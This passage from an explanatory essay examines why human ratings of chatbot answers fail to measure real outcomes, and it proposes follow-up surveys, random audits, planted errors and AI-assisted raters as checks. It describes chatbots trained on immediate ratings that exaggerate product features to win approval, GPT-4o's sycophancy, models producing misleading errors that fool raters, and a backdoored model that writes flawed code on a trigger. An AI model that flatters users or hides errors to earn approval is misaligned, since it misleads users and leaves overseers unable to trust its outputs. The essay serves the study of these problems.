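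| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, but a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

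The simulation helps because the outcome no longer depends on how the chatbot describes the product. A false claim about 8K resolution raises a customer's expectations but doesn't change the television. Even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to exaggerate if the chatbot's answer can't influence it. This was easy to arrange in a shop where each product had a list of features, but simulating how a career change will turn out is much harder.

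Even here, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product never learned of the mistake.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings should help when users eventually find out that an answer was bad, but they help less when users still can't tell, as with a tax error that nobody ever discovers. Fast feedback isn't enough on its own either. The programmers in the METR trial finished a typical task in about two hours and knew at once how long it had taken, but they still misjudged what AI had contributed.

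### When liking the answer is all that matters

Someone might object that this treats a rating as a forecast when it is only a preference. Raters say which answer they like better, and they can hardly be wrong about that, so no later outcome is needed to check the rating.

For some requests, the rater's reaction is enough to judge the output. If a user asks for a limerick and the rater laughs at one response but not the other, the only remaining question is whether users share the rater's sense of humour, and that question doesn't arise when the rater is also the user.

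But a preference between two pieces of advice depends on beliefs about the world. The customer who was told about the 8K television liked the answer because they thought it was true. A useful test of a rating is whether the rater would change it after learning what happened. In the shopping study, ratings of the first chatbot fell by more than a point out of five when the same people learned how their purchases had turned out. The early ratings were sincere, but most of the raters would probably not want a developer to treat those ratings as final.

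Paid raters also judge on behalf of a stranger, so their preference is partly a prediction about what would help that person.

The objection would hold if a developer decided that approval was its only goal. OpenAI doesn't seem to want this. It lists whether users like an answer as one consideration, alongside whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. It also withdrew a model that had done well with the people who tried it.

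So the objection resolves the problem of missing outcomes for matters of taste, but not for advice and factual questions. Most answers involve both kinds of question. A rater might reasonably prefer the warmer of two replies about a medical symptom without knowing which one got the medicine right. Separate ratings for tone and accuracy would at least show the developer which of the two the rater could judge.

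### Four ways to check the ratings

The most obvious remedy is to ask users later whether the answer worked. This is better than waiting for them to volunteer feedback, but it doesn't remove selection bias. In the earlier example, 800 users had good answers and 200 had bad ones, but 71% of the volunteered feedback was negative. If the company writes to all of them a week later, and 20% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied users reply, 33% of the replies will be negative, which is much closer to the true 20% but still well above it.

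Follow-up also can't show what a different answer would have achieved. Many people with back pain recover whatever advice they get, so users could credit a chatbot for an improvement that was coming anyway, as the flight instructor credited his criticism. If the company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the system and follows up both groups in the same way, the difference between the groups will be more informative than either group's score. The main drawback is time, because the company may have replaced both versions by the end of a long follow-up.

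Random audits work faster. The developer draws answers at random, regardless of rating, and has experts check them without a time limit. In the example with polished answers, an audit of 400 would find an error rate of about 20%, with a typical chance error of 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the visible rate of 8% is wrong. Auditing only the answers that raters complained about would miss all 120 hidden errors, because the raters approved those answers.

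For an AI developer, auditing outputs is like hiring rejected applicants at random, except that nobody has to be harmed, because an expert can check a dangerous answer that no user will see. But experts take much longer than ordinary raters, and they can be wrong too, like the physicists whose answer keys contained mistakes.

A third option is to plant known errors among the ordinary work and see how many the raters catch. Test items already do something similar, but developers mostly use them to decide which raters to keep. They can also use them to correct the error rate:

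true error rate = visible error rate ÷ share of planted errors that raters catch

If raters catch 40 of 100 planted errors and find fault with 8% of real answers, about 20% of real answers contain errors (8% ÷ 40%). Because of chance, the raters' true catch rate for such errors could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which would put the error rate between 16% and 27%. This calculation assumes that raters don't reject correct answers.

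More importantly, it assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the developer plants obvious errors, raters will catch 80% of them, and the formula will put the true error rate at 10%. The developer will then believe that errors have halved, and the test will seem to confirm it.

Wen and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' own model, which nobody had trained to mislead, it did little better than guessing. It is therefore probably safest to plant errors that the current system made and raters missed, which a random audit can supply.

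Wen and colleagues list several ways AI can also help raters directly, including breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising the answer, and having two systems argue opposite sides. Help with test cases looks especially promising for rating programs, because the students wrote only three to five tests for each wrong program that fooled them, while the full set for each problem averaged 34. At the time, though, researchers had not tested most of these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

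How much an assistant adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the rater. Suppose raters working alone catch 40% of the errors in polished answers, and the assistant catches half of the errors they miss. Raters who follow its advice will then catch 70%. If the assistant was trained on the same ratings as the system it is checking, it may miss the same errors and add very little. It could even do harm by marking a wrong answer as correct when the rater is uncertain.

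A developer can test whether an AI assistant helps raters by giving it to a random half of them and comparing how accurately the two halves rate answers that experts have already audited. Asking the raters whether it helped would be easier but less reliable, since the programmers in the METR trial thought AI had helped them even though it had slowed them down.
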